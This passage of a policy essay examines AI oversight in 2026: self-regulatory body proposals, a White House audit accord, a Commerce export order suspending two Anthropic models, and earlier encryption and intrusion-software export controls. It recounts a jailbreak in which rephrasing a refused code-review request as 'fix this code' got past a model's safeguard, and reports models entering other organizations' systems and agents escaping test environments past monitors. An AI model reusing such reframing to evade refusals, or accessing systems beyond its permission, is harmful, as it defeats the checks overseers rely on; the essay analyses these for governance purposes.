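That comparison is somewhat unfair to FINRA, because a broker can't replace it with a gentler examiner. But FINRA has failed in other ways. Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, had held a senior position at its predecessor, and neither organization uncovered the fraud. The SEC missed it too, so adding a government supervisor doesn't solve the problem by itself.

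FINRA's main protection is its board, where 12 public governors outnumber 10 from the industry. Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which the public governors acquire conflicts of interest and the board gradually loses sight of public priorities. Thomas would also give independent governors a majority. A new governor would need the support of most of the industry governors and most of the independent ones, and the supervising agency could veto the choice.

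Double approval should produce governors the companies respect. But it also lets the industry governors block any independent candidate, and they would probably use that power against their sharpest critics. Thomas has a better safeguard for the rules themselves, which would let the agency impose its own rule if the body failed to write an adequate one by a deadline.

Thomas also expects rivalry to help, because some developer will always gain from strict enforcement of a rule that burdens its competitors more. This argument is less convincing for a rule that every developer dislikes, such as a duty to publish embarrassing incidents.

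Nguyen and colleagues would instead divide the work by who pays for it. Only money from outside the industry would fund the standards that define a safe model. Developers would pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions such as the research organization RAND would carry out the evaluations. This division addresses the conflict of interest more directly than rules about board seats do, but Nguyen and colleagues don't say where the outside money would come from.

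### The accord of 29 September

The White House took a much lighter approach in September, when President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, xAI's Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House's later statement lists SpaceX in place of xAI.

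Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. It commits each company to four "layers of controls and audits", which closely resemble the way companies listed on a stock exchange check their accounts.

| Layer in the accord | Counterpart in a listed US company | What the accord lacks |
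|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models | Controls over financial reporting. The chief executive must certify the company's financial reports and can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one | A common standard, or an executive who must certify the result |
| An internal team that checks the controls | Internal audit, which the New York Stock Exchange requires | Legal protection for staff who report problems |
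| An external auditor or evaluator | An independent accounting firm that follows public standards and gives an opinion investors can read | A completion date and a duty to publish |
| An independent committee of the board | An audit committee, which must hire, pay and oversee the outside auditor | A rule on who chooses the auditor, and a definition of "independent" |

The internal controls must cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also stop models from hacking or entering technical systems "in unintended ways". By the time of the signing, Anthropic had reported four cases of its models entering other organizations' systems, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

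The external auditor must assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). The company decides what is intended, so the auditor checks its safeguards against the company's own aims. If the company designs a monitor to catch 60% of an agent's attempts to leave a test environment, and the monitor catches 60 out of 100, the auditor can truthfully report that it operates as intended, even though it missed the other 40. A financial auditor, by contrast, compares a company's accounts with accounting standards that the company didn't write.

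The accord allows an "evaluator" instead of an auditor, and an evaluator might test the model itself. A developer could get much more useful criticism by asking for both, since a model can be unsafe even when its paperwork is good.

#### Deadlines without a finish date

The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

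A company can therefore hire its auditor a month before it has standards for the auditor to check. Stan (2026) also points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company that signed a contract on 31 December and received a report three years later would have kept its promise. In contrast, the largest listed companies must file audited accounts within 60 days of the end of their financial year.

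Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force. He used to run the SEC, which supervises FINRA. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson. Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

But the task force has no statutory authority (Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). In October it told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It can't fine a company that doesn't report an incident. Its members could ask agencies to use powers they already have, such as export controls, so a developer that remembers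 June 2026 may take the warning seriously.

The accord also has no penalties of its own, though other laws might give its promises some force. If a company advertised that an independent auditor had checked its models when no auditor had, a state could sue it for deceiving consumers, much as Florida is suing OpenAI over its safety claims. A company that sells shares could also face claims from investors it had misled. A company that openly withdrew from the accord would be harder to sue, because it would not have deceived anyone.

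The signatories wrote that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Legislators could codify the four layers fairly easily, since the structure is familiar from company law. They would still have to write an AI equivalent of the standards that make a financial audit meaningful.

### What the new name changed

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed Executive Order 14434, which tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". In *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, the law firm Wiley explains that the order applies to websites, reports, letters and other non-statutory documents. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old term.

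The order defines super intelligence using the definition of AI in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people have set. An email spam filter would count as super intelligence under this definition. The order gives no agency new power to inspect spam filters or frontier models.

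The order set no deadline for switching terms, so an agency whose website still says "AI" is not violating it, as Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) notes. Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026) reports that some agencies were still using the old term in early December.

A second part of the order, which could matter more, gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition. If Congress adopted that definition in existing statutes, it could change which systems they cover. For example, a definition limited to systems that outperform humans might exclude many ordinary systems from laws on federal AI research and standards. A regulator would still gain a new power over the remaining systems only if Congress granted it.

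### Auditors and independent researchers

The word "audit" in the accord has a similar limit, because a developer that hires an auditor doesn't have to share the findings with anyone else. This puts the auditor in a very different position from an independent safety researcher, even when both have the same skills.

An auditor will usually have better access than an independent researcher, who normally has an ordinary account or the published weights of another model. To check whether a monitor works, the auditor may need to read incident records, question engineers and watch the monitor run on an unreleased model. But the accord doesn't specify what an auditor must be allowed to see, so that will depend on the contract, as it already does for outside evaluators.

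The developer also controls the auditor's pay. If a small evaluation company earns $4 million of its $5 million annual income from one developer, a harsh report could lose it 80% of its income. The developer could simply hire another auditor the next year, without ever complaining about the report. A researcher paid by a university or a foundation grant doesn't face that pressure, but may have far less money for computing.

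These arrangements determine who must keep findings confidential and who can publish them. The auditor will probably sign a non-disclosure agreement and report to the board committee. The accord doesn't require the committee to share anything with the government or the public. The independent researcher can publish, subject to the developer's terms of service, but often has less to report. As a result, someone who finds that a monitor misses 40% of escapes may be unable to warn another developer that uses it.

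The accord could also reduce independent research. Few people can test frontier models well, and six large companies are due to hire auditors by the end of December. An organization that takes one of these contracts may have to stop publishing about that developer. A developer with an auditor may also see less reason to give unpaid critics access. But steady audit work could train many more evaluators, some of whom would later work independently.

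A FINRA-style body would make examiners more independent than the accord's auditors, because a developer couldn't dismiss them. Outsiders might still learn little from it. FINRA publishes its disciplinary decisions but generally keeps its examination reports confidential, and Thomas doesn't propose a right of access for independent researchers. Thomas also expects the most sensitive cyber and biological tests to require security clearances, which would exclude foreign nationals.

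Nguyen and colleagues propose tying a developer's funding and access together in multi-year agreements, so that neither could be quietly withdrawn after a bad result. They would publish unclassified ratings, give the detailed findings to the developer and classify the details of dangerous capabilities. Researchers could compare developers' ratings, but would need the underlying findings to judge whether a rating was right.

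The six companies could adopt a simpler improvement from financial auditing without a new law. If a company withholds records that its auditor needs, the auditor must say so in the published opinion or refuse to give one. An AI auditor could likewise publish a page stating what it tested, what access it requested and what the developer refused. The page needn't reveal trade secrets or dangerous details, and independent researchers would know which parts of the model nobody outside the company had checked.

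## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic: AI as dual-use technology

Unlike the White House accord, export control law carries penalties, including prison terms. In June 2026, three months before the accord, the US Commerce Department used it to force two Anthropic models offline. Under *dual-use export controls*, companies need a licence to send abroad certain goods, software and technology that have both military and civilian uses. Officials wrote the rules for things that change hands, such as machine tools, chips and blueprints. A chatbot's user receives answers but not the model itself, so the order depended on treating the *use* of a model as an export.

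### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of Project Glasswing partners could use it, for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AISI and several private groups joined the company in thousands of hours of testing before the launch, trying to break Fable's safeguards.

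Researchers at Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models and has invested in the company, then found a way past one of those safeguards. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read their report, described the method in a response quoted in thezvi's blog post *The Once And Future Fable #3*. The researchers gave Fable some code with known flaws and some with flaws they had planted. Fable refused to "review the code for security issues". When they wrote "fix this code" instead, it complied, and they turned its repairs into test scripts through several manual steps. An attacker could in theory compare the original code with the repaired version to locate the flaw.

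The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic acknowledged that in one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But it reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all eight other models it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration.

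At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, in any country, even if that person worked for Anthropic. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and it switched off both models for everyone that night.

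Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June he exempted a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. The list included more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The exempted organizations did not have to apply for licences, but Lutnick could change the list at any time. Fable stayed offline until he withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and returned the next day.

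In exchange, Lutnick said, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and address them, work with the government on standards and releases for these models and future ones, and report malicious activity. Rinehart (2026), in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, called these terms a surrender. Lutnick also reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

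### Licences, letters and deemed exports

The main American statute on dual-use exports is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under it, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which mostly work through a public list. An exporter looks up the item and the destination country, and applies for a licence if the list requires one. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy usually also review the application.

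BIS can bypass the list by sending an *is-informed letter*, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a specified export. The requirement starts at once, and BIS doesn't have to publish it or ask for comments. Commerce has regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. A company that receives a letter can apply for a licence but must stop the exports while it waits.

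An export can take place within the United States. If the Californian company in the earlier example gives its model's weights to an Indian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco, the law treats this as an export to India, known as a *deemed export*. The rule applies to people who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents, with an exception for some refugees. It covers the "release" of technology or source code, which normally means letting someone see or learn the controlled information.

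#### What Lutnick cited

Commerce did not publish the letter, so early commentators guessed at its legal basis. Just Security suggested that Commerce had used its power to control exports that might help someone build weapons of mass destruction, as it had in its chip letters. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, thought the government was relying on the president's emergency economic powers. Both guesses proved wrong when reporters obtained a copy. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quoted the main order, and the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identified the two provisions Lutnick cited.

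The first, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela but not Britain or Canada. Commerce could argue that the risk exists everywhere because someone in Beijing can use an account registered in Toronto. But Lutnick didn't say in the letter which military-intelligence uses he had in mind, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for using this provision to require licences worldwide.

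The second, section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, comes from the 2018 act. It lets Commerce control emerging technologies that are essential to national security, including through temporary controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required" (FindLaw). An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). The power applies only to technologies that the government has already identified through an interagency process with a public comment period. Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent a letter asking whether Commerce had followed that process and, if not, why it thought it could skip it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

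#### Is a prompt an export?

Rozenshtein, a law professor, distinguishes between controlling a model's weights, its answers and access to it. The weights fit export law best, because anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights. An answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a controlled item, such as certain hacking tools, so this theory would cover a working attack program much more easily than a poem.

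Lutnick's order covered all access, which is the hardest of the three to defend. BIS told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user doesn't receive the underlying code or technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that under a 2016 rule, a merely theoretical chance of seeing technology doesn't count as releasing it. In January 2026 the House passed a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought BIS didn't already have that power.

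The government's best reply is probably that access allows *distillation*, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of this. If enough answers can reproduce part of a model's ability, access does transfer some technology. But Harvard Law Review notes that the regulations weaken this argument, because they exclude object code (the machine-readable form of a program) from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backward from it to the source code.

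No court had decided the question when Lutnick withdrew the order. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the 2018 act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). That act exempts Commerce from most of the usual rules for challenging agencies in court, so a plaintiff can't simply argue that an order was unreasonable. The withdrawal came a week after the lawsuit and removed the main reason for an injunction.

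### Why the models went offline for everyone

Anthropic says it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. An account might show an email address, a payment card and a rough location, but none of these proves citizenship, because a Mexican student may have a card issued in Texas and an American may log in from Paris.

Many people also use a model through another company's software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that even an internal tool or an automated agent could break the rules by passing a foreign employee's request to a controlled model. To comply, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationalities of both its own users and its customers' staff.

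Even a very accurate check would have left Anthropic at legal risk. If 10 million foreign users tried to get in and the check wrongly admitted one in 1,000, Anthropic would face 10,000 possible violations. Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", and a deliberate violation of the 2018 act can bring up to 20 years in prison.

Lutnick seems to have intended the full shutdown. According to a *Wall Street Journal* account quoted by thezvi, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick by phone that evening that the order meant "we can't have the model out", and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." If the account is accurate, Commerce used a rule about foreigners to get a product recall, which consumer law probably wouldn't have allowed.

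### The 2025 control on weights

The Biden administration had taken a narrower approach in January 2025. Its AI Diffusion Rule put model weights on the export control list for the first time, as item 4E091. The item covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have needed a licence to send these weights to most countries, with exceptions for companies from close allies. The rule controlled copies of the weights but not use of the model, so a researcher in India could still have questioned a covered model through a website.

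Commerce announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". Harvard Law Review treats the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown describes a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, developers no longer had to comply. Thirteen months later, the department put far broader restrictions on a single company. The old rule had all the faults of a compute threshold, but developers could at least tell from it whether their next model would be covered.

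#### What the exclusions protect

Two general exclusions in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) matter a great deal to researchers. The first covers published technology and software, meaning anything available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. A paper on a public website qualifies, and so do model weights that anyone can download and share. An is-informed letter under section 744.22(b) can apply only to items "subject to the EAR", and published material generally isn't.

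The Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might have used this exclusion, since Fable was already widely available. That seems doubtful, because Anthropic had given the public access to Fable but had not published the software itself. By contrast, a Chinese student in Boston could legally download Kimi K2.7 and give it the same code that Amazon's researchers gave Fable.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, the exclusion applies, and Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that nobody can practically contain the copies. It is less clear whether Commerce could stop a developer from publishing weights. Such an order would raise a free-speech question, as the government's earlier controls on encryption code did.

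The second exclusion covers *fundamental research*, which is work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers normally publish. Technology from such work is outside the export rules if the researchers are free to publish it. A university therefore doesn't have to apply for licences to let students of every nationality work on a new method for testing AI models.

This exclusion covers the results of research, but not every tool researchers use. Suppose an Indian doctoral student in Chicago had been studying how Fable responds to attempts to bypass its safeguards. The student's paper could have been fundamental research, but the June order would have required Anthropic to get a licence before letting the student use Fable.

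Contract terms can also affect whether research qualifies for the exclusion. The work can still qualify if a developer checks a draft only to make sure that it doesn't reveal the developer's own confidential information. But if the researchers agree that the developer may block the results, they are no longer free to publish and may lose the exclusion. Universities therefore have a legal as well as an academic reason to refuse redaction rights like those Anthropic had over some of its outside testers' findings in 2025.

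### Who lost access

Every outside customer lost access to both models on the night of 12 June, including American safety researchers, to whom the order didn't apply. The approved institutions got Mythos 5 back after two weeks, and the public got Fable back on 1 July. In the meantime, CAISI, the Commerce Department's evaluator, tested Fable's old and new safeguards.

The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein warned that it could keep out the researchers needed to fix the flaw. Foreign employees were exempt for Mythos 5 from 26 June, but the exemption didn't mention Fable. Anthropic still trained a new classifier before the order ended, so the order didn't stop work on the flaw altogether. Anthropic didn't say in its announcements how much work its foreign staff had to give up.

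Foreign nationals at American universities lost Fable along with everyone else. If Anthropic had restored it for Americans only, a laboratory with eight American members and four foreign ones would have had to keep the four from using the model and check that no shared tool was sending it their requests. Lutnick withdrew the order before any laboratory had to do this for Fable. The exemption for Mythos 5 could still have caused a similar problem, because it covered an approved organization's foreign employees, but a foreign student who wasn't on the payroll would have needed separate permission.

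#### Foreign evaluators

The order made no exception for Britain's AISI, which had tested Fable's safeguards before the launch. The British government asked the White House to restore British access and was told there was "zero chance", according to a source quoted in The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. AISI had to postpone any follow-up work on the released models. Security teams in allied countries that used Mythos to protect their networks also lost access, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) noted.

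The greater fear was that foreign evaluators would permanently lose early access. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI early access, although comparable American organizations received it, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. This was reportedly the first time a developer had withheld a major model from AISI before launch. OpenAI had given AISI pre-release access to GPT-6 Astra only days earlier. There is no good evidence that the export order caused Anthropic's decision, since the order had ended two months before and Anthropic hasn't explained its reasons.

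*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that evaluators will need more access as models improve, because flaws will become harder to find. Evaluators that can lose access overnight because of their nationality will find it difficult to plan that work.

#### The security specialists' letter

Stamos organized an open letter asking Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the order. It had more than 40 signatures by the evening of 14 June, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and Reuters counted more than 80 a day later. The signatories included staff of Nvidia, Adobe and Zoom, and academics from Johns Hopkins and elsewhere, according to Defense One (2026).

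They argued that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that Amazon's method allowed only secure code review, SC Media reported. In Hendrix's (2026) interview, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*, Stamos said that Amazon had not got Fable to do what made Mythos dangerous. Mythos can search an enormous program for hours, find many flaws and combine them into a working attack.

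Most of the signatories were judging a report they hadn't read. Moussouris appears to have been the only outside expert who had read it, and her account supports them. Their warning that the order would hurt defenders more than attackers is harder to check. Stamos himself thought it lucky that Fable had been out for less than a week, because few companies had come to depend on it. The signatories were free to publish their objections but couldn't run new tests on Fable to support them.

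### What the government gained, and how

The government got a stronger safeguard within 18 days. Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models, computing power for their research, and prompt notice of serious bypasses. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others began drafting a common scale for how severe a bypass is. Severity on the draft scale depends on how much ability the bypass gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find.

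In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless sets out the argument that if officials believe a bypass might give foreign attackers dangerous abilities, it is safer to stop access first and settle the technical dispute later. Waiting would have been a serious mistake if the bypass had been as bad as Sacks said. Officials also say they had asked Anthropic to act voluntarily before Lutnick sent the letter.

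But the new classifier was a modest improvement, because the 99% figure applies to only one method and the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic says CAISI found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why Fable had to be shut down over a task that Kimi K2.7 could also do.

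Amazon's report makes an even weaker case for shutting down Mythos 5, because it concerned protections that Mythos mostly didn't have, and Mythos's users were vetted partners. Semafor had reported a separate American worry that some partners were too close to China, but Commerce could have dealt with those partners individually, as it did when it later approved organizations by name.

The government also aimed the order at one company and reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its refusal to allow certain military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. These facts don't prove that officials wanted to punish Anthropic, but officials published no test results or common standard that would help an outsider rule it out.

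Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the process before a House committee in July, in testimony reported by S&P Global (2026). He said the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risk, and named CAISI when members asked who had done the evaluation. No other department had reviewed the letter, and Kessler said none had to, because is-informed letters don't go through the same process as licence applications.

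That answer works for section 744.22(b), which lets BIS notify a company directly. It is much less convincing for section 4817, which requires several departments to identify the technology first. Kessler may have meant that section 744.22(b) was enough by itself. If so, Commerce would have to defend a worldwide order using a provision about military intelligence in a few countries.

Kessler also told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary testing process that President Trump set up by executive order on 2 June. OpenAI had already limited its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners at the government's request. The June letter therefore gave officials some influence over developers that never received one. Outsiders are even less likely to see the terms of a request than those of a formal order.

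Commerce has a more open way to act quickly. As Mayer Brown suggests, BIS could put models with specified abilities into 0Y521, a temporary category on the public control list. BIS used this category in January 2020 for software that automatically analyses satellite images. The control took effect the day it was published, applied to every company that made such software, and exempted exports to Canada. A similar rule for AI would still have to solve the problem of remote access. But Anthropic's competitors could have checked their own models against it, and independent researchers could have tested whether it described a real danger.

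## Encryption and intrusion software: what earlier export controls did to researchers

The export order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, too short to show how export rules affect research, but two older controls lasted much longer. The United States restricted exports of encryption software for decades, and in 2013 a group of 41 states agreed to control tools for breaking into computers. Both controls affected academics and security testers who had nothing to sell abroad, and governments eventually wrote exemptions for much of their work.

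### From munition to dual-use product

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Armies and spies depend on it, so until 1996 the State Department kept most encryption software on the US Munitions List, alongside weapons. By then banks and online shops needed encryption too. On 15 November 1996 President Clinton ordered non-military encryption moved to the Commerce Department's dual-use list. His memorandum, *Encryption Export Policy* (White House, 1996), cited civilian privacy and the value of the market to American companies.

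The move changed the agency in charge but kept most of the restrictions. The Bureau of Export Administration, now called BIS, published the new rules that December in *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), where it wrote that the transfer "maintains a continuity of controls". The bureau required a licence for exports to every country except Canada and judged most applications case by case. The State, Defense, Energy and Justice Departments and the arms-control agency could review applications, and Justice also gained a vote on the committees that reviewed encryption exports. Officials had 90 days to decide or refer a case to the president, who had no deadline, and applicants couldn't challenge the decision in court.

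Companies could export products with 56-bit keys on easier terms if they committed to developing "key recovery", which would let officials with legal authority decode a message without the user's knowledge. A 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possible values. That was too few to keep messages secure by 1998, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours.

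The dual-use list usually protected researchers by excluding published software and fundamental research, but officials removed those exclusions for encryption software. Clinton's executive order, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996), justified this by the software's "functional capacity" rather than any information it conveyed. Putting source code on a website that foreigners could reach now counted as an export. Code printed in a book was exempt, though the bureau reserved the right to control pages that a scanner could easily read.

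### What Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, devised an encryption method he called Snuffle. He wanted to share it with other cryptographers as a mathematical paper, as source code, and as English instructions that translated the code almost word for word. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence for all three. He sued in February 1995. That June the department said the paper was not restricted after all.

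Bernstein wrote Snuffle partly to protest the export rules. They covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short fingerprint that is very hard to reverse. Bernstein showed that a few pages of code could turn such a function into an encryption system, so he thought it absurd to control one and not the other. His code left out the hash function, so it couldn't encrypt anything by itself.

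The trial judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, ruled for Bernstein under both the State Department's rules and the Commerce Department's. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, agreed by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*. Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that programmers write source code for people to read, and that cryptographers use it to express ideas much as economists use graphs. Requiring a licence before publication was therefore a *prior restraint* on speech. American courts allow such restraints only with strict safeguards, but the export rules had no firm deadline, no court review and no real limit on officials' discretion.

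The government had argued that code falls outside the Constitution's protection because it can control a machine. Fletcher rejected this, but stressed that her ruling did not cover all software and left open the status of machine-readable object code. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He thought exporting encryption code was closer to conduct than to speech, because most people who obtain it want to use it rather than discuss it.

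Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department decided that four of his five programs needed an export licence. He could export the first chapter of his textbook on paper, but would need a licence for an electronic copy that contained the controlled code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects source code. It also said that national security can outweigh that protection, and sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether it did.

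#### How far the rulings bind today

The 1999 *Bernstein* opinion is not binding because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it that September so that a larger panel could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The government changed the rules before the rehearing. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let researchers post public source code without review if they emailed the bureau the code's web address.

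Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome. At a hearing in 2002, a government lawyer assured Judge Patel that officials did not want an email each time researchers at a conference changed an algorithm. She dismissed the case the next year without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional. She wrote that he could return if he faced a "concrete threat of enforcement" (Bernstein 2003, *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*). He had won four rulings against the earlier rules, but the courts had suspended the 1997 injunction during the appeal, so the controls stayed in force until the government chose to relax them.

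*Junger* is still good law, but it binds federal courts only in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, not those in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. The ruling also requires courts to weigh speech against the government's interest, and the government can win. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court accepted that code is speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs.

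American cryptographers are now free to publish encryption source code mostly because of a regulation that officials could amend. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption items*, public source code is now outside the export rules, and authors have to notify the government only if their code uses "non-standard cryptography", such as an unpublished algorithm.

### Intrusion software and the 2015 proposal

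The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods, which each state then controls under its own law. In December 2013, after reports that companies had sold spyware to repressive governments, members added items connected with "intrusion software". The term covers software that evades a computer's security tools or defeats its defences, and takes data or makes a program follow outside instructions. Members controlled the products used to create, deliver or operate this software, and the *technology* (know-how) for developing it, but not the software itself.

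Security researchers objected that they use the same know-how. Suppose a researcher in Chicago finds a flaw in a Korean company's phone. The company may not take the flaw seriously until it sees a working attack, so the researcher writes one and explains how it gets past the phone's defences. That explanation can count as technology for developing intrusion software. The exclusion for published technology applies if the researcher publishes the explanation immediately, but not if the researcher sends it privately so that the company can repair the phone first. A control written this way discourages researchers from reporting flaws privately, which is safer than publishing them immediately.

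BIS's proposal of May 2015 (Federal Register, 2015) made these fears more concrete. It required a licence for exports to every country except Canada and listed "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation" of computers as controlled technology. BIS would normally refuse a licence for anything with a "zero-day" capability, an attack on a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about. Researchers who report new flaws regularly deal with zero-days. BIS could also demand source code from applicants.

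Under the proposal, licence applications would have received favourable treatment for exports to American companies' subsidiaries in most countries and to commercial partners in allied ones, but companies would still have had to apply. BIS asked companies how many deemed-export licences they would need, since a security team with foreign members might need permission for an internal conversation. BIS received 264 comments, according to the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). Google said it might need thousands of licences.

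BIS never put the proposal into force, and in 2016 the United States asked the other members to change the control. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Disclosure here means reporting a flaw to, or analysing it with, those responsible for fixing it or coordinating the repair. The members also narrowed the control on software to tools for commanding and controlling intrusion software, and excluded ordinary updates.

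The American version took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. It includes a licence exception for "authorized cybersecurity exports", which covers most trade in these items. Exporters still need a licence for many sales to governments in countries such as China and Russia. They can't use the exception if they have reason to know that someone will use the item on a system without its owner's permission. The Chicago researcher can now write to the Korean company freely, but the disclosure exemption doesn't cover sending the same attack to a friend who has no part in repairing the phone, which would need to qualify under another exception.

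### Did the rules deter research?

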